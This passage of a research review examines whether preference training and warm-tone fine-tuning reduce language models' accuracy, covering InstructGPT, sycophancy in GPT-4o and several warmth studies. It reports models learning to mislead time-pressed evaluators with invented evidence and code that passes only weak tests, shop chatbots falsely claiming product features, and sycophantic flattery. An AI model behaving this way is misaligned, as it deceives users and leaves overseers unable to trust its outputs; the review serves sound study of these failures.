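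*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the reward as the sum of an answer's true usefulness and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are fairly common, a model can reach an arbitrarily high reward while becoming hardly more useful, even with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If large errors are very rare and the error is independent of usefulness, training does make the model more useful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that when the error has a heavier tail than the real goal, the correlation between the reward and that goal may fade to zero or turn negative under strong optimization pressure. These results assume that the reward includes the real goal, whereas a reward that leaves out accuracy has no term for it.

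In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the edits that looked best early in training tended to look worst later. They measured the gap between an answer's score from the unedited reward model and its average score from two stronger ones, which stood in for true quality. Their forecast ranked the six edits almost perfectly by their effect on this gap during steps 20 to 30, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. The reversal also appeared with a different training algorithm.

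The reversal did not appear when Wang and colleagues replaced the reward model with one of three better ones instead of editing it artificially. The gap shrank under all three, and the order was the same at step 200 as at the start. They suspect that reversals follow edits that make the reward model reward a common feature less, because the model being trained then moves furthest from where it started. This explanation is exploratory. In a later test, the trained model did move further after such edits, but this did not make its answers worse.

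### Competition for effort

The covariance formula takes the relation between accuracy and reward as given, so it doesn't explain why accurate answers would earn less. One possible reason is that accuracy takes effort that could have gone into something the reward counts.

The classic treatment of this problem is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991). They discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents feared they would neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests didn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows when teachers would neglect these qualities.

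In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, at a personal cost that depends on the whole combination. The employer can't see the effort, only an imperfect measure of some of its results, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus in proportion to that measure. The worker puts more effort into each task until the extra pay no longer covers the extra cost. Suppose a school can measure the teaching of basic skills reliably but can't measure the teaching of higher-order thinking at all. The best bonus for basic skills is then

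$$\alpha = B_1 - k B_2$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking. The number $k$ is how much effort on thinking the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. (In the paper's notation it is $C_{12}/C_{22}$, a ratio of second derivatives of the cost.)

If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on thinking ($k = 0.5$), the best bonus for basic skills is 0.5. If $k$ is 0, the tasks don't compete and the school should pay the full value. The value of $k$ can also be negative, for example if preparing a lesson on basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking. A bonus for basic skills then increases both kinds of teaching, so the best bonus is more than basic skills are worth on their own.

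Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that paying no bonus can be best. In their example, a building contractor must divide attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and courtesy and care, which the homeowner can't. Any bonus for finishing on time makes the contractor devote all attention to that. The result depends on three assumptions: attention spent on one task is unavailable for the other, the job is worthless without some care, and the contractor will do some work for a fixed wage. If the contractor wouldn't work for a fixed wage, removing the bonus would leave the homeowner with no work done.

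Language models don't get tired or take a wage, so the theory applies to them only by analogy. But they do have limited room for their answers and reasoning. If the user wants two sentences about leftover rice, a sentence of encouragement takes the place of one about toxins. A model that reasons before it answers can likewise use its allotted words to plan the tone instead of checking the facts. However, working out a detailed answer may help a model catch its mistakes. Rewarding detail would then be like rewarding basic skills when $k$ is negative, and accuracy would improve even though it isn't rewarded.

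In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the economists' model directly to AI. They assume that an answer has several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the AI divides limited effort among them. They also assume that the AI's behaviour is shaped partly by the evaluation and partly by its developers' real goals. Under these assumptions, they prove that each quality outside the evaluation gets at most the ideal amount of effort, and usually less.

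But a quality can fall short of the ideal and still improve during training. Suppose accuracy and warmth are equally valuable, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal is to spend half the effort on each. If the evaluation covers only warmth and has as much influence on the model as the developers' goals do, the model spends 80% of its effort on warmth and 20% on accuracy. If the base model had spent only 10% on accuracy, training would still have doubled that share. Wang and Huang prove that a narrowed evaluation makes the model fall short of the ideal, which is a weaker claim than step 5 of the argument, that training lowers accuracy.

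They say that no alignment researcher should be able to deny their basic assumptions, and the assumption that a model's computation is finite is hard to dispute. Their formal model later makes a more doubtful assumption, that each quality depends only on the effort devoted to it. This rules out cases where effort on detail also improves accuracy, and Holmstrom and Milgrom found that in such cases rewarding one task helps the other.

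### Rewards that omit attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a harsher result. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once. The reward counts only some of the attributes, and the AI system keeps changing the world to increase the reward.

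Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute the reward omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the reward, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

The paper illustrates this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement quality.

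As a made-up starting point, suppose revenue and engagement are at 1 each, diversity and well-being are at 5 each, for a total value of 12, and nothing can fall below 0. At first the system can raise revenue and engagement without lowering diversity or well-being, and when both reach 5 the total is 20, the highest possible. After that, it can increase its reward only by cutting diversity and well-being. It ends with those at 0, revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, and a total of 14.1.

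Optimisation went too far in this example, but the result is still better than the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving the omitted attributes to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". Their second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any fixed reward that leaves something out eventually makes people worse off. First, pushing any attribute far enough must make the world either impossible or undesirable, which happens, for example, when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough for the loss to outweigh everything gained elsewhere. The harm can be arbitrarily large if that attribute can fall far enough.

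Accuracy can't fall below zero, so whether its loss outweighs the gains in rewarded qualities depends on what users ask about. A model that always gets film trivia wrong might still be fun to talk to, but one that always gets drug doses wrong would be worse than having no model, however kind it was.

The theorems also assume that the system optimises its reward completely and that more of a rewarded attribute always raises the reward. In practice, developers usually stop early and penalise large departures from the base model, and an answer that meets every criterion on a checklist can't score any higher. Once all the sampled answers to a question get full marks, group relative policy optimisation has no score differences to act on and stops changing the model. Accuracy may have fallen by then, but the reward provides no incentive to reduce it further.

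Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss disappears if the system can keep the omitted attributes at their starting values, because any increase in a suitably designed reward is then a real gain. People can also avoid the loss by repeatedly updating the reward to cover whatever matters most at the time, as long as the system changes things slowly enough and doesn't waste resources.

Limited resources can also change the covariance from positive to negative during training. While a model has room to improve, its better answers may be more detailed and more accurate, so the covariance is positive and rewarding detail improves accuracy. Once each added detail replaces a fact check, the most detailed answers are the least accurate, and the same reward lowers accuracy.

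## Truthfulness after training on general preference ratings

When the reward doesn't count accuracy, accuracy can in theory rise or fall, so only measurements on trained models can show which happened in a given case. In the best-known studies, raters variously put accuracy second to helpfulness, had no instructions about it, lacked the time to check it, or couldn't see the facts needed to judge it. The models trained on these ratings changed in different ways. None of these studies told raters to ignore accuracy, unlike the College Board, which told its SAT essay scorers to do so.

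### InstructGPT, where truthfulness came second

The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT in 2022 put helpfulness above truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues reversed that order for the final evaluation because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. Even then, a less truthful answer could rank higher if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

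So the training rubric gave truthfulness lower priority but still included it. Contractors also generally skipped tasks beyond their expertise, and Ouyang and colleagues told them to reward "epistemic humility", or admitting uncertainty. Their rankings therefore partly reflected accuracy, so step 2 of the argument, that raters keep accuracy out of their ratings, doesn't hold here.

InstructGPT was trained from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, in two main stages. In the supervised stage, it learned to imitate contractors' answers. In the preference stage, it learned to raise its score from the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues tested each version on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The table shows the share of the largest models' answers that were automatically scored as true, with the share scored as both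 true and informative in brackets.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | After the supervised stage | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sample questions with answers | 28.4% (25.1%) | 51.5% (27.1%) | 71.2% (68.9%) |
| Instruction to answer only if certain | 57.0% (22.6%) | 66.5% (25.7%) | 81.5% (49.4%) |
| Both | 43.8% (24.2%) | 85.2% (20.6%) | 61.0% (31.5%) |

InstructGPT beat GPT-3 under every prompt. Compared with the supervised model, the preference stage raised the share of true answers under two prompts and lowered it sharply under the third. Under that third prompt, 85.2% of the supervised model's answers were true, but most of these were uninformative, presumably because the prompt told it to reply "I have no comment" when in doubt. InstructGPT answered more questions, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

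The automatic metrics behind these scores overstate the gains of the InstructGPT models trained on preferences. This error affects the last column, which matters most here. Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, in their acknowledgements for pointing it out. Human graders still found an improvement over GPT-3, which the paper describes as "small but significant" in one place and as a doubling of truthful and informative answers in another. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

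Contractors also checked for made-up information in tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied. They found it in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. InstructGPT had gone through both stages of training, so this comparison can't show whether the preference stage helped or hurt.

Some of the improvement may reflect caution more than knowledge. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer, offered several theories from "some experts", and added that no hard scientific evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges too much partly because they told contractors to reward humility. Hedged answers are less likely to contain outright falsehoods, but this one still accepts the false premise that eating socks after meditating is important.

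Reading comprehension declined more. On SQuAD, a test of short answers drawn from a passage, the largest supervised model scored 57.7 and the version trained further on preferences alone scored 43.7. The score depends on word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct but wordier answer also loses marks. Ouyang and colleagues raised the score to 59.9 by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates, and the models their paper calls InstructGPT include this mixture. The mixture doesn't explain the gains on TruthfulQA, though, because the version without it gave more true answers under all three prompts.

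InstructGPT's truthfulness held up, and probably improved, even though truthfulness was only the raters' second priority. This result provides little evidence about what would have happened if they had disregarded truth altogether.

### A decline that came mostly from imitation

A later experiment, reported by Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, had the opposite result. They trained three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and one Llama model with 7 billion. The training data was about 100,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They describe such datasets as general-purpose, with no explicit consideration of qualities like truthfulness, so truthfulness was excluded here by omission.

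In the supervised stage, each model learned to imitate the preferred response in every pair. Li and colleagues then trained the models further in two separate ways, one with a reward model and one with direct preference optimisation. They tested truthfulness with multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, each with four or five options.

Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the four models and both methods. This appears to be a relative change rather than a drop of 25 percentage points, because the paper reports other changes that way. Most of the decline came in the supervised stage, before preference optimisation began.

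That weakens the case against preference optimisation. The argument about narrowed rubrics concerns a reward that favours some of a model's answers over others. Imitation involves no reward, and a model that imitates a text learns all of it, including the errors. A language model wrote the responses in this dataset, so imitating them could have passed on its mistakes, however well the raters chose.

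The same experiment's toxicity results show how the two stages can differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, the preferred responses had an average toxicity of 0.13 and the rejected ones 0.18, but the models' toxicity rose in the supervised stage and fell in the preference stage. Li and colleagues explain that some preferred responses were still toxic, so imitating them taught the models toxicity, while comparing them with rejected responses taught the models to avoid it. The changes were small and probably within the margin of error, but the same could happen with accuracy if the preferred responses were more accurate than the rejected ones but less accurate than what the model would have said before.

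The ratings did influence the supervised stage, since they determined which responses the models imitated. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 70% of all responses are right, independently of each other. Then 42% of pairs contain one right and one wrong response. If raters choose the wrong one in 55% of those pairs, 67.9% of the preferred responses are right, a drop of only 2.1 percentage points. For the share to fall by a quarter, from 70% to 52.5%, raters would have to choose the wrong one about 92% of the time. This suggests that a modest preference for wrong answers can't cause so large a decline just by affecting which responses the models imitate.

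A direct test would be to train one copy of the model on the preferred responses and another on the rejected ones. If both became equally inaccurate, the raters' choices would not be the cause.

The supervised stage of InstructGPT's training raised the largest model's automatic truthfulness scores, possibly because the examples it imitated came from contractors whom OpenAI had screened. Model size may also matter. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models, but InstructGPT's gains on TruthfulQA were clearest in its larger versions, and the version that scored below GPT-3 had only 1.3 billion parameters.

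The result is also uncertain because the test is multiple choice. Random guessing scores 20% to 25% on questions with four or five options, and a small model trained on conversations might get worse at picking from a list without telling users more falsehoods.

### Evaluators short of time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested how training a model affects people who have to check its answers under a time limit. The evaluators were asked only to decide whether an answer was correct, so their instructions neither excluded accuracy nor failed to mention it.

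In one task, the model read a long passage, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. Wen and colleagues first trained models with about 7 billion parameters to imitate good solutions, then optimised them against a reward.

The experiment used two rewards for the questions. The first came from a reward model trained on judgements that people made, with no time limit, about similar arguments. The second came from a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots and pick the better one. Chatbot Arena doesn't specifically ask users to judge accuracy, so the second reward leaves it out as an explicit criterion.

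For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgements. True correctness, which meant passing every test in a much larger set, had a correlation of only 0.49.

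Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten. Both groups earned more for correct decisions and didn't know which model had produced each answer.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
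|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The last column covers only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators accepted far more of these wrong answers after training, although they spent as much time on them or slightly more. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. Their approval rate rose by only 6.0 points there while their error rate rose by 15.6, which implies that they also rejected more right answers.

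Evaluators' comments help explain why they were fooled. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and some switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more coherent and used more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on running simple tests, which the programs passed. One program passed all the evaluators' tests but failed nearly three-quarters of the full set. The version the model wrote before training passed more of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find.

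Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

The result shows that training can make errors harder to notice even when accuracy does not decline. This is a separate harm from lower accuracy, and perhaps a worse one for users. A developer who relied on these evaluators would have reported progress when there was none.

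The time limit makes the study less general. Hardly anyone can read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, so the readers had to depend on the model's argument, much as Hosking and colleagues' hurried crowdworkers depended on tone. Readers given a few hours might have caught most of the errors. The models were also small and apparently had trouble improving at the tasks under the flawed rewards, which left persuasion as the easier way to score. A stronger model might score more easily by answering correctly. Wen and colleagues add that they studied only two kinds of task and didn't vary the evaluators' ability, and that more detailed feedback might make evaluators harder to mislead.

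### Customers who couldn't see the facts

Some raters can't check an answer no matter how much time they have. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a shop where a chatbot could see a table of product features but the customer could not. A customer who wanted a television with 8K resolution, for example, had to rely on the chatbot to learn which ones had it.

A large Llama model played the customer, comparing pairs of conversations and picking the one with the better service before it learned whether the product met its needs. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 such comparisons for each training task, and trained Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They didn't instruct the simulated customer to ignore accuracy, but it had no way of knowing whether the chatbot was telling the truth.

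As training continued, customers' satisfaction rose while the value they got from their purchases fell. Liang and colleagues scored each outcome as −1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 if the customer bought the cheapest suitable product. In the main experiment, the average value ended below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing.

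The follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what the trained chatbots said. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit", speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The study used 1,200 shopping scenarios, each in three versions. The chatbot's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted in the first version, showed that it lacked the feature in the second, and left this unknown in the third. The table shows how often the larger model claimed that the product had the feature.

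| Information given to the chatbot | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The share of claims that matched the chatbot's information fell from 71% to 44%, averaged over the three versions. This is the clearest drop in accuracy among the experiments on general preferences.

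The first row also improved, because a chatbot that habitually says yes is right when the answer is yes. If the chatbot had always had full information and more than about 78% of products had offered the desired feature, the same changes in behaviour would have made it more accurate overall. The experiment focused on cases where the truth would disappoint the customer. It therefore demonstrates well what happens when raters prefer wrong answers, but it is poor evidence of how often they do so in ordinary conversations.

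#### Whether the chatbot knew better

Liang and colleagues argue that training made the chatbot less committed to reporting the truth without making it much more confused about what was true. This is a claim about honesty, meaning whether a model's statements match its own beliefs. They estimated the chatbot's belief $p$ by giving it a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it put on the statement being true. They then compared $p$ with its actual claim $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", using a "Bullshit Index":

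$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between beliefs and claims. The index is 0 if the two are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are unrelated. A model that systematically lies also scores close to 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285.

The index also rises when a model becomes more willing to say yes, even if its claims still depend on its beliefs. Suppose the probabilities a model assigns to statements are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims a statement is true whenever its probability $p$ is above 0.5. Its index is 0.13. If the threshold drops to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, although the model's beliefs still completely determine its claims. This increase is larger than the one in the experiment, so the index can't distinguish indifference to the truth from a strong tendency to say yes. Either would mislead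 a customer, but developers might need to fix them differently.

A model judge also checked for four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering, or using true statements to give a false impression. In the shop, training increased paltering by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, and the other two by less. All four rose by about 8% to 10% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of AI assistant, and by 4% to 10% on political questions.

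These labels are less reliable than the count of false product claims because people hardly agreed on them. Their agreement scores were between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model judge matched the majority of people 70% to 90% of the time. It always matched when at least 80% of people agreed, but many cases weren't that clear.

Liang and colleagues also tested larger, better-known models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They varied these models' prompts, not their training, so the results don't show how training on preference ratings affected the models.

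#### What changed when raters learned the outcome

As a control in the original shop experiment, Liang and colleagues trained a second set of chatbots in the same way, except that the simulated customer learned whether the purchase met its needs before choosing between conversations. For these chatbots, both customer satisfaction and the value of purchases rose during training. In one example, the original chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the control chatbot admitted that none of them did.

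Two hundred people then each shopped with one of the two chatbots. At first, they rated both about equally, with averages of 3.74 out of 5 for the first and 3.69 for the second. After buyers found out what they had bought, the first chatbot's rating dropped to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

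This comparison supports a causal claim much better than a before-and-after test does, because both chatbots were trained on preferences about the same kind of conversation, and the difference was whether the rater knew the outcome. It also shows that a chatbot trained only with simulated people misled real ones.

After ordinary preference training, the 8-billion-parameter model lied about most missing features in the shop, but its truthfulness fell much less outside it. On TrustLLM, a collection of tests that the chatbots hadn't trained for, its average score for avoiding false or invented content went from 0.44 to 0.43. Its score fell on question answering and dialogue but rose by 0.01 on summarising and multiple choice. However, Liang and colleagues report a decline on TruthfulQA.

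### The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

The best-known case outside a laboratory is the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025 and started withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse.

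The new reward from users' clicks, which OpenAI partly blames, had no rubric, so accuracy affected it only if the user noticed an error and cared about it. Someone who likes the confident answer about leftover rice will probably click before eating the rice. But OpenAI's other reward signals did account for correctness. The new signal diluted them, so it demoted accuracy, as InstructGPT did, more than it excluded it.

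The update is weak evidence about truthfulness. OpenAI's account gives no accuracy measurements from before and after it. A sycophantic model can be inaccurate, as when it agrees with a false belief, but it can also encourage someone's anger without stating anything false. The update also changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and users' saved memories, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

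The account is more informative about why nobody stopped the release. Results from OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions, using measures such as thumbs-up clicks and side-by-side preferences. Those measures resembled the new reward, so they also failed to detect sycophancy, and users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the positive results from users.

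OpenAI already tested for hallucination and deception, but it had used those tests more to track progress than to block releases. After the withdrawal, it promised to treat both problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when users' reactions looked good.

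## Whether helpfulness and truthfulness conflict

OpenAI has promised to stop a launch over hallucination even when users like the model, so it assumes that people can like a model that misinforms them. People often call this a conflict between helpfulness and truthfulness, a phrase that covers three separate claims.

One claim is that in some situations no true answer can do what the person wants. Suppose a man whose dog has died asks whether it would have lived if he had called the vet a day earlier. If it probably would have, a truthful chatbot may not be able to comfort him as well as a lying one. To test the claim, you could write the best true answer and the best false one, then ask people who know all the facts which they would rather receive.

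Another claim is that raters reward false answers even when true ones would serve them better. For example, a rater might prefer confident advice to reheat old rice, even though they don't want food poisoning. Researchers can test this claim by showing raters true and false answers to the same question and comparing the ratings.

The remaining claim is that training a model to be more helpful makes it less truthful, even if every training example is true. For example, a model trained on sympathetic replies about grief might start agreeing with users who say the Earth is flat. To test this, you could train copies of one model on the same content, keeping the original tone for one copy and using different tones for the others, then compare their accuracy.

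Better ratings could correct raters' mistakes, but they wouldn't help the man whose dog died.

### When the truth disappoints

In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, real buyers turned against the misleading chatbot once they knew what they had bought. The truth conflicted with their satisfaction at the time, but not with what they wanted from the purchase. A shop that only wants the sale has a more lasting reason to mislead, but its interests conflict with the customer's.

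Comfort is a harder case, because the dog's owner may never learn that the chatbot lied. The chatbot can tell the truth and still choose what to emphasize, such as how hard it is to spot illness in an animal. But the truth may comfort him less than a lie would, and some people in his position might prefer the lie.

Most factual questions don't force a choice between helpfulness and truthfulness. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write empathetic and plain answers to factual questions, using the known correct answer as a guide. In one question, a user who had taken up gardening to cope with a difficult time had planted 90 geraniums and 40 fewer petunias, and wanted the total. Both answers gave 140, and the empathetic one added a wish that the garden would bring peace and joy.

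### What raters reward

NVIDIA has released two datasets that show how closely ratings of helpfulness follow ratings of correctness. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) has 37,120 responses, each rated by one person. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) has 21,362 responses, each rated by at least three people. Raters scored every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. The table shows how strongly each of those four correlated with helpfulness.

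| Quality | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In the first dataset, all four qualities together explained 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explained 72.7% (the square of its correlation with helpfulness), so once the correctness rating is known, the other three ratings barely improve a prediction of how helpful the rater found the response.

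These figures are evidence against the idea that raters prefer falsehood, but they overstate how well ratings protect accuracy. The guidelines for both datasets defined correctness to include covering everything the user asked for, so a true but incomplete answer lost marks for correctness as well as helpfulness. The HelpSteer2 guidelines also described helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", which would include correctness. The same people gave both ratings, so one may have influenced the other through a halo effect.

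The truthfulness ratings measure how correct an answer seemed to raters, so they could agree perfectly with the helpfulness ratings and both could still reward a dangerous answer that every rater mistook for correct. The correlations also mix answers to different questions, whereas training depends on how the ratings vary together across answers to the same question.

Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became a stronger predictor of helpfulness in HelpSteer2 because nearly all the responses were coherent, so their helpfulness depended mainly on whether they contained factual errors. But HelpSteer2 also had a wider spread of scores than the first dataset. Its developers used several raters per response, kept the three who agreed most, and removed responses on which raters still disagreed widely. Any of these differences could have raised the correlation without raters caring more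 about facts.

The raters in these datasets seem to have cared about correctness when they thought they could judge it. That fits the experiments by Hosking and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which raters tried to find errors but missed them.

### Training models to be warm

The claim about learning has been tested most directly in a dispute over warmth. Warmth is only one part of helpfulness, but developers deliberately train for it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) defined warmth as how far a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions, friendliness and sociability. They noted that people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship, and suspected that models trained on human writing had likewise learned to associate warmth with being less truthful.

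Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, containing 3,667 responses. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each response as if the user's closest friend had written it, while preserving the facts. They then trained five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, to imitate the warm versions. Nobody rated the answers, so the experiment shows what a model learns from a warm style rather than what a rubric rewards.

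The researchers tested each model before and after on questions with settled answers, and had GPT-4o grade the free-text replies. The warm models made more errors on all four tests:

| Test | Average rise in error rate |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.4 points |
| Disinformation, including conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.9 points |

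The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so these are large increases. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.

Warm models made 6.8 points more errors than the originals on plain questions, and 11 points more when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The gap was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. Even without a stated belief, sadness widened the gap to 11.9 points, while admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.2.

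*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes sample replies. When asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat, a Llama model trained to be warm replied that it was glad the user had raised the question and that many such foods can sometimes "sneak in" meat ingredients.

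#### The cold-tone control

Further training can damage a model regardless of the tone it teaches. To check whether this explained the warm models' errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. The 2025 version had this control for only two models. Before publication, the researchers added GPT-4o and softened the title from "makes them less reliable" to "can reduce accuracy".

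Training the cold models to be direct might itself have improved their accuracy, so the gap between them and the warm models could overstate the harm done by warmth. But if training on these conversations reduced accuracy regardless of tone, the cold models should have become less accurate too, and they mostly didn't.

Warm replies were also shorter (734 characters on average, against 877), and shorter replies tended to contain more errors. After adjusting for length, warmth still raised the error rate by 7.0 points, down from 7.4.

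### The same data without a change of tone

Shi and colleagues argue that Ibrahim and colleagues needed a copy of the model trained on the original, unaltered responses. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and prepared three versions of it. The first kept the original responses, and the second made them all warm. The third matched the tone to the request: direct for factual and technical questions, firm for correcting users, professional for medical and safety topics, and warm for emotional support.

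They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version. The table averages the three models' results. MASK measures honesty rather than accuracy by testing whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it reports when asked neutrally.

| Test | Before training | Original tone | All warm | Matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
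| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| MASK honesty | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |
| Empathy in counselling (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 3.28 |

Accuracy fell about as much in the copy trained with the original tone as in the copy trained to be warmer. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a shift in the data, because the models were trained on long, varied conversations and then tested mostly on single questions.

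This is a good reason to doubt that warmth caused all of the damage in the earlier study, but the studies differ in three ways, so warmth may still have caused some of it.

The new study used small models. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger ones. They also saw signs of general damage in their smallest model, whose score on a broad knowledge test fell by 8.6 points. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, may harm small models in ways that hide any effect of tone.

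Shi and colleagues also trained their models on about five times as many conversations, counting repeats, as Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was twice as high. This heavier training would make general damage more likely.

The difference I would expect to matter most is the form of the questions, though neither team tested it directly.

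Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA and scored TriviaQA by exact match. A model that only has to pick an option has little chance to soften a correction or humour the user. Ibrahim and colleagues graded free-text replies, and all but the smallest of their warm models also maintained their performance on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Settling the question would require training larger models on warm, cold and unchanged responses and grading their free-text answers.

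The studies also differ on the effect of emotional prompts. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to test questions. The remarks changed their warm models' scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA by at most 5 points, about as much as they changed the scores of models not trained for warmth. They raised MASK honesty scores in every model tested. The largest drop was in the original Llama model's medical reasoning score, which fell from 43% to 29%, partly because the model sometimes referred distressed users to crisis services instead of answering.

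### Honesty after training on matched data

If a shift in the data causes the harm, training on material closer to the tests should do less harm. Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 examples from ten datasets covering skills such as mathematics, medicine and emotional support. GPT-4o wrote two sets of answers, one warm throughout and the other with its tone matched to the subject.

Accuracy held up much better. The all-warm training changed scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA by no more than 3 points in any model, which supports their explanation. But honesty on MASK fell in all three models:

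| Model | Before training | All warm | Matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
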